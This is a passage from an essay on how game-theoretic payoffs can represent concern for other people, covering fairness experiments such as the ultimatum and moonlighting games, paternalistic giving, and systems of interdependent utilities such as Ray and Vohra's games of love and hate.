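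Lehtinen thinks the method has trouble even without this complication, since players never choose directly between outcomes and an observer sees only the outcomes they reach in equilibrium. To give Adam a choice between two certain outcomes, an experimenter has to take Eve out of the game, which turns it into a one-person decision. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent preferences the players already have, and that their choices in the game cannot define them.

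Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, start from different evidence. They suppose that a player can rank her own actions for every belief she might hold about the state of the world, which in a game means what the others will do. Under certain conditions, these rankings yield a matrix with one utility for each combination of an action and a state. To apply this to Ann, we can treat each combination of Bo's taste and Bo's action as a state. We can then use the beliefs at which she is indifferent between the opera and the film to work out how much she gains by joining him in one state compared with another.

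Such rankings still do not fully determine her utility. Adding 10 to Ann's payoff in every outcome where Bo loves opera raises her expected utility by 10*p* whether she chooses the opera or the film, so all her choices stay the same. Her choices in the game therefore do not show whether she is overjoyed to have an opera-loving friend or merely enjoys the opera more when Bo loves it.

The extra 10 is irrelevant to predicting what Ann will do this evening, but it matters if we want to know how well her life is going or whether she would try to change Bo's tastes. Choices outside the game can give some evidence about it. If Ann has two friends who are alike except that one loves opera, her invitations can show which sort of friend she would rather have.

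How much utility Ann would give up to learn Bo's tastes also reveals something about her preferences. Suppose again that Bo will follow her and that *p* is 1/2. If she has to decide without asking him, she expects 2 from either place. If she can ask first, she gets 3 from the opera with an opera lover and 2 from the film with a film lover, an average of 2.5. She would therefore give up as much as half a unit of utility to find out. The unsympathetic Ann would give up nothing, since she goes to the opera whatever he answers. So a preference about preferences is only partly difficult to reveal. The difficulty lies mostly in revealing how glad Ann is about Bo's tastes, and much less in revealing how his tastes affect what she wants to do.

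### How finely can we describe an outcome?

A theorist who includes Bo's taste in the description of an evening could also include his motives, or how the two of them reached their decision. In the dictator game, one person divides money and the other has no say. Ismail and Peeters (2023), in *Social preferences and expected utility*, quote Gilboa and Schmeidler's remark that a dictator need not treat "I get $90" as equivalent to having chosen to take $90 and leave $10 for the other player. Gilboa and Schmeidler regard such distinctions as what separates a game from a one-person decision, but they do not claim that expected utility can cover every social or psychological payoff.

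Sen uses the term "comprehensive outcome" for a result together with the process that led to it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he won't rush to take it himself. His preferences look inconsistent if we describe the outcome only as "sitting in the best chair", because he sits in the same chair either way. If we also include how he came to sit there, his preferences can be understood as good manners.

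This is a sensible thing to say about the guest, but it is hard to know where to stop, because distinguishing outcomes more finely can make any choices consistent with transitivity. Suppose Ann chooses the opera over a film, a film over an evening at home, and an evening at home over the opera. Her choices seem to violate transitivity. But if we treat an evening at home after turning down the opera as a different outcome from an evening at home after turning down a film, and divide the other two options in the same way, there are six outcomes instead of three, and her choices among them form no cycle.

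In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Ann's preferences remain cyclic unless turning down the opera gives her some reason to value her evening at home differently. The rule also allows the payoffs to reflect Bo's tastes, because a friend's boredom is a good reason to prefer another evening. But someone has to judge which differences supply reasons, and the axioms cannot settle this because they apply only once the outcomes have been described.

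Binmore instead asks whether a fitted utility function predicts what people do in at least some new situations. He grants that a theorist can make any behaviour consistent by adding enough parameters to a model. In his view, the economists who attribute concern for others to inexperienced experimental subjects have had no genuine success at prediction.

Ann's type-dependent payoffs can be tested against her behaviour. Suppose that Bo's chance *q* of going to the opera is the same whatever his taste, and that we have seen Ann switch from the film to the opera at *q* = 2/5 when she is sure that he loves opera, 2/3 when she is sure that he doesn't, and 1/2 when the odds are even. These observations determine everything about her payoffs that affects her behaviour in the game. The model then predicts that she will switch at 4/7 when the chance that he loves opera is one in four. If she switches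 at any other value, the model is wrong. A theorist could explain the failure by treating an opera with a probably bored Bo as a new kind of outcome, but the model would then make no testable prediction.

### The parent's coin toss

The remaining difficulty is the independence axiom. In Machina's example, a mother with one treat would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to her son or her daughter. The economist Peter Diamond had used a similar example in 1967 to argue against Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which implies that an impartial person should be indifferent among the three options.

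Because the mother is indifferent between the two sure gifts, both have the same utility, say 1. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, so under expected utility theory she should be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving either gift outright. The same is true of any other number, since the average of two equal numbers is that number.

She cares about how the chances are divided between the children. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2025) explain her preference by supposing that a 1/2 chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. For example, let a chance *c* of the treat for either child be worth √*c* to her. A sure gift gives one child a chance of 1 and the other 0, for a total value of 1. The toss gives each child a chance of 1/2, for a total value of about 1.41.

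The square root causes the conflict. A mother who valued a chance of *c* at *c* would score all three options at 1 and satisfy independence, even though she cared only about her children's expected shares. Ann's concern for Bo also satisfies independence, because 1 + 2*p* is linear in *p*.

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, find that the conflict is general. Most economic models of concern for others describe preferences only over outcomes that are certain, and Fudenberg and Levine consider two obvious ways to extend these models to lotteries. The first takes the expected value of the person's utility over the final outcomes. This satisfies independence but excludes ex ante fairness, the concern that people have fair chances before the result is known. The second puts each individual's expected utility into the model in place of a certain outcome.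 This may preserve ex ante fairness, but it violates independence and excludes ex post fairness, the concern that the final results are fair.

Ismail and Peeters claim that the two can coexist, and their example shows under what conditions. Alice plays a game with Bob, who tosses a coin to choose his action. Her first action gives her expected winnings of 5 and Bob 10, her second gives her 15 and Bob 10, and if she also tosses a coin, they expect 10 each. Alice loses one unit of utility whenever their expected winnings are unequal. Suppose she would value her two actions at 5 and 15 if she faced the same gambles against nature, without Bob. With Bob, they are worth 4 and 14, so expected utility requires her coin toss to be worth the average, 9. But tossing makes their expected winnings equal, so she loses nothing for inequality, and if she valued the toss at 10 without Bob, it would still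 be worth 10 with him.

The numbers match only if Alice values the toss at 9 when she is alone, so her dislike of randomising in itself must exactly equal her liking for it for Bob's sake. This seems to move the problem to the solitary decision more than solve it, because Alice now violates expected utility there. Ismail and Peeters prove that if she satisfies expected utility in both settings, her social utility must be linear in each player's probabilities, which rules out a preference for more equal expected payoffs.

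The usual defence of the axiom is to redescribe the outcomes, as mentioned earlier, so that getting the treat after a fair toss counts as a different outcome from getting it by the mother's choice. If each sure gift has a utility of 1 and each result of a fair toss has a utility of 1.2, the toss has an expected utility of 1.2 and the mother prefers it. This doesn't violate independence, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two sure gifts.

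This redescription passes Broome's test, since fairness is a reason to care how a child got a treat. But it is hard to reconcile with the theorem. The theorem assumes preferences over all lotteries, including one that yields "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" with certainty, and a toss she was certain to win wouldn't be fair.

Bradley and Stefánsson make the mother's preference look stranger by adding a third person. In a family version of their example, she can give the whole treat to a third child, or toss a coin to decide which of the other two gets the treat minus a crumb. However the coin lands, she would rather the third child got the whole treat than the winner got a slightly smaller one. Yet if the crumb is small enough, she prefers to toss. She seems to choose an option that turns out worse in every case, and once the coin has landed, she has a motive to ignore it and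 give the whole treat to the third child.

Machina and others have asked a related question about the original story. Why doesn't the mother toss again after the coin lands in the daughter's favour, since she still has one treat and two children? Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would make the first unfair. The son would get the treat if he won the first toss, or if his sister won the first and he won the second. His chance would be 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and hers would be 1/4. Similarly, they argue that the mother should not turn to the third child after the toss, because she would be taking back the chances she had given the other two.

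Trautmann and Wakker (2010) defend the mother's consistency by appealing to resolute choice, in which a person makes a plan and carries it out even where someone starting afresh might choose differently. On both accounts, what she should do with the treat depends on a coin toss that has already happened. If there had been no toss, she would have good reason to hold one. A game theorist therefore cannot reuse her payoff for "the daughter gets the treat" in another game without checking that the daughter gets it in the same way.

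## What do experiments show about responses to other people's motives and wishes?

Machina's mother cares how a child came to get the treat as well as which child got it. Economists have looked for the same kind of concern in laboratory experiments where strangers divide small sums of money. The experimenter can keep the sums fixed and change only what one person's action reveals about that person. Other experiments test whether people who help others go by what those others want or by what they themselves think best.

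### The ultimatum game and inequality aversion

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, say $10, between herself and a responder. If he accepts the offer, they divide the money as she suggested. If he rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about his own money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this offers him as little as she can. In practice, many responders reject low offers.

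The responder moves last, so if the proposer's motives affect his answer, it can't be because they help him predict what she will do.

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that responders dislike inequality. Let *x* be a player's own money and *y* the other player's. The player's utility is

*x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0).

Here α measures how much she minds having less than the other player and β how much she minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α. Suppose the proposer offers 8/2, meaning 8 for herself and 2 for the responder. Accepting gives him a utility of 2 − 6α and rejecting gives him 0, so he rejects if α is above 1/3. He accepts an equal split whatever his α.

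This is an ordinary payoff function that includes the proposer's money but not her utility. In several rival models of social preferences, people care about the total payoff or the welfare of the group. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that all these models, including this one, assume that the utility of a decision depends only on its economic outcome. A responder with such preferences gives the same answer to an 8/2 offer regardless of how the proposer came to make it.

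### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this by letting proposers choose between only two offers. One was always 8/2, and the other was 5/5, 2/8, 10/0 or 8/2, depending on the game. When both offers were 8/2, the proposer had no real choice. Half of the 90 participants were responders, and each said in advance how he would answer every offer in all four games.

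For *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, Hinz and Nicklisch (2015) later ran twelve such games online with 496 students in Hamburg, 427 of them responders. Four of these games closely match the original four, and the table gives the share of responders who rejected 8/2 in each.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Falk and colleagues | Hinz and Nicklisch |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | 57% |
| 2/8 (3/7 in Hamburg) | 27% | 48% |
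| 8/2 again | 18% | 35% |
| 10/0 (9/1 in Hamburg) | 9% | 32% |

Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts the same number in every row of a column, since the responders with an α above 1/3 are the same people in every game. Instead, the numbers differ across games, and their order is the same in both columns. Responders reject 8/2 most often when the proposer could have offered an equal split, and least often when the proposer's only alternative was worse for the responder.

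Rejection rates are much higher in Hamburg, perhaps partly because the stakes were low. Hinz and Nicklisch paid about one responder in ten, for one of the twelve games, at two euros a point. Turning down 2 points therefore cost a responder about three cents on average, even if he was sure to receive that offer. Because rejection cost so little, the ordering of the rates is better evidence than any single rate.

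Outcomes matter too. In Hamburg, 152 responders rejected an 8/2 split when the proposer had no choice, and 137 rejected it when she had chosen it over 9/1. Inequality aversion describes the choices of the 107 who rejected it both times well. But it cannot describe the choices of the 71 people who accepted 8/2 when the proposer had no choice and rejected it when she could have offered 3/7.

Responders also seem to consider whether the proposer could have made a worse offer. With 5/5 as the only alternative, 57% of the Hamburg responders rejected 8/2, but only 50% did so when the proposer could also have offered 9/1 or 10/0. Hinz and Nicklisch ran five games with four possible offers each. Rejection rates were 48% and 50% in the two games that included 10/0, and between 59% and 62% in the three that did not. Responders apparently see a proposer as less greedy for taking eight if she could have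 kept everything. Neither of the two formal theories of reciprocity that Hinz and Nicklisch tested predicts this pattern.

### What an ordinary payoff function can still fit

Falk and colleagues conclude that their result casts doubt on defining an action's utility by its consequences alone, regardless of which alternatives were available. This counts against payoffs that depend only on money, but not against von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because the axioms don't require outcomes to be sums of money.

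A game tree shows every sequence of moves that could occur, and a theorist can attach a payoff to each complete path through it. Suppose a responder gets 0 from any rejection, and accepting 8/2 is worth −1 to him in the game with 5/5 but 1 in the game with 10/0. He then rejects the offer in the first game and accepts it in the second, maximising expected utility in both. Ismail and Peeters' framework allows for this by defining a player's utility over the players' strategies and recording the money separately.

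This answer is weak because nothing connects the −1 with the 1. To predict the Hamburg results rather than record them, a theorist needs a rule for how the alternatives change the payoff. The theories of intention and reciprocity discussed later are attempts to supply one, and some also let payoffs depend on what the players believe.

Changing the alternatives also may not isolate the responder's reaction to the proposer's motives. Choosing 8/2 over 5/5 is evidence that the proposer is greedy, but the 5/5 might matter even to a responder who never thinks about her motives, because 2 is disappointing when he could have had 5. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep the possible outcomes fixed and take the choice away from the proposer.

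### Offers that nobody chose

In 1995, Sally Blount asked responders for the smallest share of $10 they would accept. The average answer was $2.91 when the offer came from another player who would keep the rest, and $1.20 when a random device generated it.

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder whose minimum acceptable offer is $2.91 has an α, or dislike of being behind, of about 0.70, and one whose minimum is $1.20 has an α of about 0.16. To fit both averages, the typical responder's α would have to fall by more than three quarters when a machine makes the offer, even though the same offer leaves the same gap in money.

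Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2000), in *Testing Theories of Fairness*, praise Blount for giving the random device the same distribution of offers as the human proposers, but they find two faults in her design. Responders in the human condition, unlike those in the random condition, also had to decide as proposers before they learned their role, and putting themselves in the proposer's place might have changed their answers. In one treatment, participants were meant to believe that other people were making the offers, but the experimenters had written them, and some participants may have guessed this.

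Their own experiment, run in Zurich in 1998, used the "moonlighting game", in which people can be kind as well as unkind. Players A and B start with 12 points each, and each point is worth one Swiss franc. A can take up to 6 points from B or give her up to 6, and the experimenter triples whatever A gives. B can then reward A by giving him points one for one, or punish him by spending one point for every three that he loses. She decides in advance how to respond to each of A's thirteen possible moves.

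In one treatment, A chose his own move. In the other, an experimenter threw two ten-sided dice in front of each B to determine A's move. The odds of each move came from the choices people had made in an earlier study. The Bs in both treatments saw these odds, so they had the same reasons to expect a good or a bad move.

Suppose A ends up taking 6 points, so that he has 18 and B has 6, a gap of 12. Each point B spends on punishment takes 3 from him, so the gap shrinks by 2. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, she should keep punishing until both have nothing if α is above 1/2, and do nothing if α is below 1/2. Her best choice in the model is the same whether A or the dice took her points.

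The 33 Bs who responded to A's own choice cut his payoff by 8.1 points on average when he took 6 points, and about a quarter of them took away all 18. The 23 who responded to a dice roll cut it by 1.4 points. When A gave 6 points, Bs rewarded him with 6.6 on average if he had chosen to give and 1.4 if the dice had chosen for him. The median B in the dice treatment neither punished nor rewarded any move.

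Falk and colleagues estimate that each extra point of generosity earned A about 1.2 points when A was responsible for it and about 0.3 when A was not. The second figure is only weakly significant, but 39% of the Bs in the dice treatment still punished or rewarded systematically. Another 30% behaved as if they cared only about their own money, which nobody did in the other treatment. These percentages are rough because each group was small, but the difference between the treatments is significant at the 5% level for eleven of the twelve moves in which A gave or took something, and at the 10% level for the twelfth.

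Disappointment can't easily explain this, because a B who lost points to the dice could also have had a better result, with the same odds. The treatments differ in whether A was responsible. Earlier experimenters had found little sign that people reward good intentions. Falk and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the first movers in most of those experiments could choose how generous to be but could not do harm.

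The dice treatment also separates B's dislike of the distribution from her response to A's action. Ismail and Peeters compare a game to the same gambles against nature, which does not separate them. When B loses 6 points to the dice, she still faces a richer person, so any punishment must come from her dislike of the distribution. If she punishes more when A chose to take the points, the additional punishment is her response to his choice.

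B responds to A's willingness to seek more money at her expense or give it up for her benefit. This is not evidence that she takes on his preferences. She can assume that he would like more money in both treatments, so if his wishes affected her directly, they would have affected her as much after the dice roll as after his own choice. The experiment cannot show whether she is reacting to that one act or to the kind of person she thinks he is.

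### When only the words change

Responses can change even when the money, the alternatives and the person responsible all stay the same. Capraro and colleagues review experiments in which only the wording differs. In an ultimatum game run by Eriksson and colleagues, responders refused low offers more often when the instructions called refusing "reject the proposer's offer" than when they called it "decrease the proposer's payoff". Liberman and colleagues found more cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma when they called it the "community game" than when they called it the "Wall Street game".

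Capraro and colleagues also collected 61 sets of instructions for the dictator game from 12 research articles. They had the language model GPT-4 estimate how people would rate each of the main choices, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). The average estimated rating was 2.6 for keeping everything, 5.2 for an equal split and 5.4 for giving everything away. They report that these ratings help explain how much people gave, beyond what the money alone can explain. One weakness of the method is that GPT-4's training text may have included the results of such experiments.

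The effects of wording are hard to explain with theories of intention as well as with theories of money. Perhaps responders avoid "decrease the proposer's payoff" because it sounds spiteful and they don't want to see themselves that way. A theorist could redescribe the outcomes to include the wording, but would still have to say in advance which words matter. Experiments on intentions should keep the instructions in two treatments as similar as possible, because a responder who reads that a person "chose" an offer may be reacting to the word as well as the choice.

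### Giving people what they want, or what is good for them

A responder who punishes greed is reacting to a motive. Someone who helps a stranger must instead decide whose judgement of the stranger's good to follow. A non-paternalistic altruist, like Edgeworth's sympathetic bargainer, cares how well off the other person is in that person's own judgement. A paternalistic altruist cares about what the other person gets, but relies on her own judgement of how good it is for them.

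Gifts in kind can show whether a donor goes by the recipient's preferences. Suppose a box of nicotine patches costs 100 kronor, and a smoker would pay only 40 for it. A donor who goes by his preferences should give him the 100 kronor in cash instead, because it is worth more to him. If she counts her own 100 kronor fully and gives his benefit weight λ, she gives cash when λ is above 1 but would need a λ above 2.5 to give patches. If he was going to buy the patches anyway, cash is just as good for him. Such a donor therefore has no reason to prefer giving patches, and she should give less when patches are all she can give.

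In *Is Altruism Paternalistic?*, Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007) let people donate to a diabetes patient who smoked. When some participants could give only money and others only nicotine patches, the average donation was 40% larger in the group that could give patches. When participants could give both, patches made up more than 90% of the value of the average donation.

Most of these donors evidently cared more about the patient's health than about his spending power, but they may not have been overriding his wishes. Many smokers want to quit and don't trust themselves with the money, so a donor might give patches to support the preference she thinks he would endorse on reflection. She would still be responding to what he wants, but choosing which of his wants to support.

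In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), some participants, called choice architects, decided which options other participants, the choosers, could have. The options were smaller payments sooner or larger payments later. Choice architects often removed the smaller, earlier payments, even when they could have given advice instead, and they believed that the choosers would benefit.

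Choice architects removed impatient options even when every payment lay in the future, so the usual justification for such an intervention, that people give in to the temptation of immediate money, did not apply. Ambuehl and colleagues then tested whether people take away the options that they wish they could resist themselves or push others towards the choices that they themselves aspire to make. The evidence favoured the second explanation. Participants' behaviour in the laboratory also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

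These results count against the idea that people who care about others respond mainly to what those others want. They are also easier to represent in the standard model. If Ann wants Bo to hear more opera because she thinks it is good for him, her payoff depends on where he spends the evening, not on whether he enjoys it. One number for each action profile is then enough to describe her preferences, and she needs to know his tastes only to predict whether he will go to the film instead.

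But people do not always impose their own view. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) ran two large experiments with members of the American public. Participants could intervene when another person was mistaken about the available options and was about to make a choice that was wrong by that person's own standards. A large majority were willing to provide the missing information, but only a minority would take away that person's choice. This is consistent with respect for other people's choices being fairly common, though the situation was also easier than the one Ambuehl and colleagues studied, because correcting a factual mistake serves the other person's preferences, while stopping someone from taking money early may go against them.

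In all of these experiments on giving, the helper could already have her own idea of a good result. The experimenters were not testing whether another person's preferences change what someone wants for herself, which is the influence Stirling has in mind. A direct test would have to remove the other ways Bo's preferences can matter to Ann. She might rank several evenings out for herself, learn how Bo ranks them, and then rank them again, knowing that he will not be there and will never hear what she chose. If her ranking moved towards his, she could not be predicting him or trying to please him. She might still be treating his taste as a sign of which opera is worth hearing, so the experimenter would need options that she already knows as well as he does.

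## What happens when each person's utility depends on the other's utility?

A theorist can substitute Bo's utility into Ann's payoff if Bo does not care about Ann in return. But friends usually care about each other. If Ann and Bo are each happier when the other is happy, the theorist cannot work out either utility before the other.

Economists treat this as a pair of simultaneous equations. Let *x*₁ be Ann's private enjoyment of an evening, meaning what she would get out of it if she cared nothing for Bo, and let *x*₂ be Bo's. Suppose for now that we can measure both in the same units. The simplest system of interdependent utilities is

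*U*₁ = *x*₁ + *aU*₂

*U*₂ = *x*₂ + *bU*₁

where *a* is the weight Ann gives to Bo's utility and *b* is the weight he gives to hers. Substituting the equation for *U*₂ into the one for *U*₁ gives *U*₁ = *x*₁ + *ax*₂ + *abU*₁. Rearranging this, and doing the same for Bo, gives

*U*₁ = (*x*₁ + *ax*₂) / (1 − *ab*)

*U*₂ = (*x*₂ + *bx*₁) / (1 − *ab*).

If Ann's private enjoyment is 4, Bo's is 2 and both weights are 0.5, her utility is 5/0.75 = 6.67 and his is 4/0.75 = 5.33. These figures are consistent, since 6.67 is 4 plus half of 5.33, and 5.33 is 2 plus half of 6.67.

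### When mutual concern has no sensible solution

If both weights are 1, Ann's utility has to be 4 more than Bo's while Bo's is 2 more than Ann's, which is impossible. With these weights, the equations have a solution only if the two private enjoyments add up to zero, and then they have infinitely many.

If both weights are 2, there is a solution, but it makes no sense. Ann's utility is −2.67 and Bo's is −3.33, although both are enjoying themselves and wish each other well. If Ann's enjoyment rises from 4 to 5, her utility falls to −3.

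Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, quote a diagnosis that the economist David Pearce gave in 1983. If Ann's enjoyment drops by one unit, her utility drops by 1, which lowers Bo's by 2, which lowers hers by a further 4, and the decline never stops. The negative solution satisfies the equations, but Ann and Bo could not reach it by reacting to each other.

Following the reactions also shows when the system works. Start Ann and Bo at their private enjoyments of 4 and 2, and let each repeatedly adjust to the other's latest utility. With weights of 0.5, Ann's utility goes from 4 to 5, 6, 6.25 and 6.5 on its way to 6.67. Each effect that travels from Ann to Bo and back is multiplied by *ab*, so her utility is

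(*x*₁ + *ax*₂)(1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + …).

With positive weights, the series in the second bracket has a finite sum exactly when *ab* is less than 1, in which case it equals 1/(1 − *ab*). One weight can be above 1 if the other is small enough. For example, Ann could give Bo's utility a weight of 1.5 if he gave hers 0.5.

*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) avoids explosive systems by requiring each person's weights on their own enjoyment and on the other's utility to add up to 1. The product of the two people's weights on each other's utility is then below 1 unless both give their own enjoyment no weight, in which case the equations imply only that the two utilities are equal. Simon and colleagues think that an analyst who asked real people about their preferences would be unlikely to find an explosive pair. That may be true, but requiring the weights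 to add up to 1 rules out such pairs in advance.

Other systems have several sensible-looking solutions. In an example that Ray and Vohra take from Vásquez and Weretka, each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both can have a utility of 0 or both can have a utility of 1. The couple could be happy or miserable while doing exactly the same things, which an ordinary payoff table cannot represent. The unhappy solution is unstable here, because if either person's utility rises even slightly above 0, both utilities move towards 1 as each person reacts to the other. With a different curve, both solutions could be stable, and a theorist would then have to include the couple's mood in the description of the outcome.

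### The same preferences without the loop

When *ab* is less than 1, the denominator 1 − *ab* is a positive constant, so dividing by it doesn't affect anyone's preferences, even over lotteries. Ann therefore ranks evenings by *x*₁ + *ax*₂ and Bo ranks them by *x*₂ + *bx*₁. Although each person's utility depends on the other's, these are ordinary utility functions, the same as those of Edgeworth's sympathetic bargainers, with *a* and *b* as the coefficients of sympathy.

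The reduction also works in reverse. Green's *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) studies ways of judging policies by people's preferences as well as their objective interests. Ray and Vohra point out that his argument turns preferences over everyone's interests into interdependent utilities. For two people who each give the other's private enjoyment a weight of 0.5, the result is *U*₁ = 0.75*x*₁ + 0.5*U*₂. So we cannot tell from their choices whether each cares about the other's private enjoyment or total utility.

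The conversion fails for one kind of couple, in which each person values the other's enjoyment more than their own. Suppose Ann ranks evenings by *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and Bo by *x*₂ + 2*x*₁. Such preferences are possible, and they explain why two people might each insist that the other take the last seat on a bus. But the conversion gives *U*₁ = −3*x*₁ + 2*U*₂, which implies that Ann dislikes her own enjoyment. These preferences therefore cannot be written as a positive weight on each person's own enjoyment plus a weight on the other's total utility.

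Even a loving couple can disagree about what to do. Ted Bergstrom's puzzle *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) concerns Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. They wear "abdominal hedonimeters" under flimsy clothing, presumably so that each can see how happy the other is. Suppose they have 10 ounces to share, each one's private enjoyment is the square root of the ounces eaten, and each gives the other's happiness a weight of 0.5. Each would then prefer to eat 8 ounces and leave the other 2. As the weights rise towards 1, both come to favour equal portions. But if the weights rise to 2, the solution to the equations implies that both would be happiest with no spaghetti.

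### Whose judgement of Bo's good?

The feedback arises only with what Simon and colleagues call "general" altruism, in which Ann cares about Bo's total utility, including whatever he gets from caring about others. With "specific" altruism, she cares about his private enjoyment. Both forms are non-paternalistic because they use Bo's judgement of what is good for him. A paternalistic Ann has a utility of *x*₁ + *ag*(*y*), where *y* is what Bo gets and *g* is her own judgement of how good it is for him. His preferences don't appear in this formula, so there is no feedback. Simon and colleagues prefer general altruism because it leaves the sources of Bo's wellbeing up to him.

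To defer to Bo's judgement, Ann must agree with him about the relative sizes of improvements in his outcome, as well as how his outcomes rank. Suppose Bo thinks that the first hour of a concert adds as much to his evening as the next three. Ann might agree that more music is better for him but think that every hour adds the same amount. She would then trade her own comfort for his hours of music at rates that do not reflect how much he enjoys them. To use a single function *x*₂ in both people's additive preferences, Simon and colleagues need a condition they call midvalue consistency: if one person regards two successive improvements in someone's outcome as equal, the other must too.

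### Chains and larger groups

With three people, concern can reach someone whom the first person has never met. Suppose Ann gives Bo's utility a weight of 0.5, Bo gives the same weight to the utility of his brother Cy, and Cy cares only about himself. Then *U*<sub>Cy</sub> = *x*<sub>Cy</sub> and *U*<sub>Bo</sub> = *x*<sub>Bo</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>Cy</sub>, so

*U*<sub>Ann</sub> = *x*<sub>Ann</sub> + 0.5*x*<sub>Bo</sub> + 0.25*x*<sub>Cy</sub>.

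Ann will give up a little of her own enjoyment for Cy's sake even though she has no direct concern for him. Simon and colleagues call this a provocative feature of altruistic models. It is reasonable if Bo's happiness does depend on Cy's. Ann might also dislike Cy, and a direct weight of −0.25 on his utility would exactly cancel the concern she has for him through Bo. If she cared only about Bo's private enjoyment, her utility would not depend on Cy's at all.

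For any number of people, put the weights in a matrix *A*, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight person *i* gives to person *j*'s utility, with zeros on the diagonal. The system and its solution are

*U* = *x* + *AU*, so *U* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*x*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The solution is also the sum *x* + *Ax* + *A*²*x* + …, as long as the sum converges. The term *Ax* is people's concern for the enjoyment of those they care about directly, *A*²*x* is concern that passes through one other person, and so on. The sum converges for every *x* exactly when all the eigenvalues of *A* have an absolute value below 1. For two people, the eigenvalues are ±√(*ab*), so with positive weights this is the same condition as before.

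Checking each pair of people separately is not enough. Suppose three friends each give a weight of 0.6 to the utility of each of the others. The product of the two weights in any pair is only 0.36. But if each friend has a private enjoyment of 1, then by symmetry *U* = 1 + 1.2*U*, so everyone's utility is −5. With weights of 0.4, everyone's utility is 5.

In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) asks when a system of interdependent utility functions gives each person a unique utility for every allocation of goods. He shows that the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices covers the well-behaved systems. This requires that, for some choice of units, the weights each person gives to everyone else's utility add up to less than 1. He extends the theory to infinitely many people, which lets him study families that continue forever. If each generation gives the next one's utility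 a weight of 0.5, it values its grandchildren's private enjoyment at a quarter of its own and its great-grandchildren's at an eighth. He also covers families in which parents and children care about each other.

If no chain of concern leads back to the person it started from, as in the chain from Ann to Cy, the sum ends after a few terms, however large the weights are. The sum can grow without limit only if there is a loop, and Stirling and Felin's one-way influence rules out loops.

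### Games of love and hate

Ray and Vohra study games in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and on the other players' payoffs, whereas in the standard form it depends directly on everyone's actions. In their games, the other players' actions affect her only by changing those players' own payoffs.

"Games of Love and Hate" requires the system of interdependent utilities to be coherent, which means that each action profile determines exactly one set of utilities and that utilities do not grow without bound. The system must stay coherent when we fix some players' utilities, and each player's payoff must change continuously with the others' payoffs. The paper calls a game that meets these conditions a game of love and hate, and proves that every Nash equilibrium in such a game is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other action profile would make somebody better off without making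 anybody worse off. The result holds whether the players love each other, hate each other, or do some of each.

In one example, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and each gets the most private utility, 1.5, from choosing 0.5. If each also subtracts half of the other's utility, both choose 0.5 and get 1. If each adds half of the other's utility instead, both still choose 0.5 but get 3. Love and hate therefore change the players' utilities but not their choices. A hostile player would get 1.25 if her opponent chose 0, but he won't choose it, because his own utility would fall to 0.5.

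These players affect each other's utility only through their own. When a player is already doing the best she can for herself, a small change in her action has almost no effect on her own utility, so it has almost no effect on anyone else's either. Ray and Vohra offer this only as a rough intuition for smooth payoffs. Their proof relies on showing that a change of action benefits a player after everyone has reacted if and only if it would have benefited her with the others' utilities held fixed.

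The theorem can fail when the effects of each person's utility on the other's grow with each round of feedback. Ray and Vohra credit Bergstrom with a story in which Hatfield and McCoy each have a utility equal to their enjoyment of whiskey minus twice the other's utility. Solving the two equations shows that each man is better off drinking nothing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both drank than if neither did.

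We can write the prisoner's dilemma in the same way. Let a suspect's private enjoyment be 6 if he stays quiet and 3 if he informs, and let him subtract twice his partner's utility. The solution is

*U*₁ = (2*x*₂ − *x*₁)/3.

This gives 2 to each if both stay quiet, 1 to each if both inform, and 3 and 0 if only one informs. These are the payoffs of the original dilemma. But each weight is −2, so their product is 4 and the feedback grows without limit. Ray and Vohra prove that every version of the prisoner's dilemma in which payoffs depend continuously on other payoffs is incoherent. Their result fits the story, because an informer harms his partner by sending him to prison, whether or not informing makes the informer happy.

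The result therefore doesn't show that people who care about each other will avoid bad equilibria, and Ray and Vohra don't claim that their class of games is common. Ann and Bo's evening is outside it, because Ann is unhappy alone at the opera however much Bo is enjoying himself elsewhere. Ray and Vohra apply their result to a problem in political philosophy. Sen had argued that when people's choices affect others, letting people run their own lives freely can leave everyone worse off. Ray and Vohra show that this cannot happen in a coherent system where people's choices affect others only through utilities.

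### Helping and harming within a family

In families, people's actions usually affect one another directly. In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) applied interdependent preferences to family life, charity, envy and hatred. His best-known result is the Rotten Kid Theorem. In *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom (2005) describes it as the claim that if a caring head of the household gives money to every other member, even a selfish member will act to maximise the family's total income.

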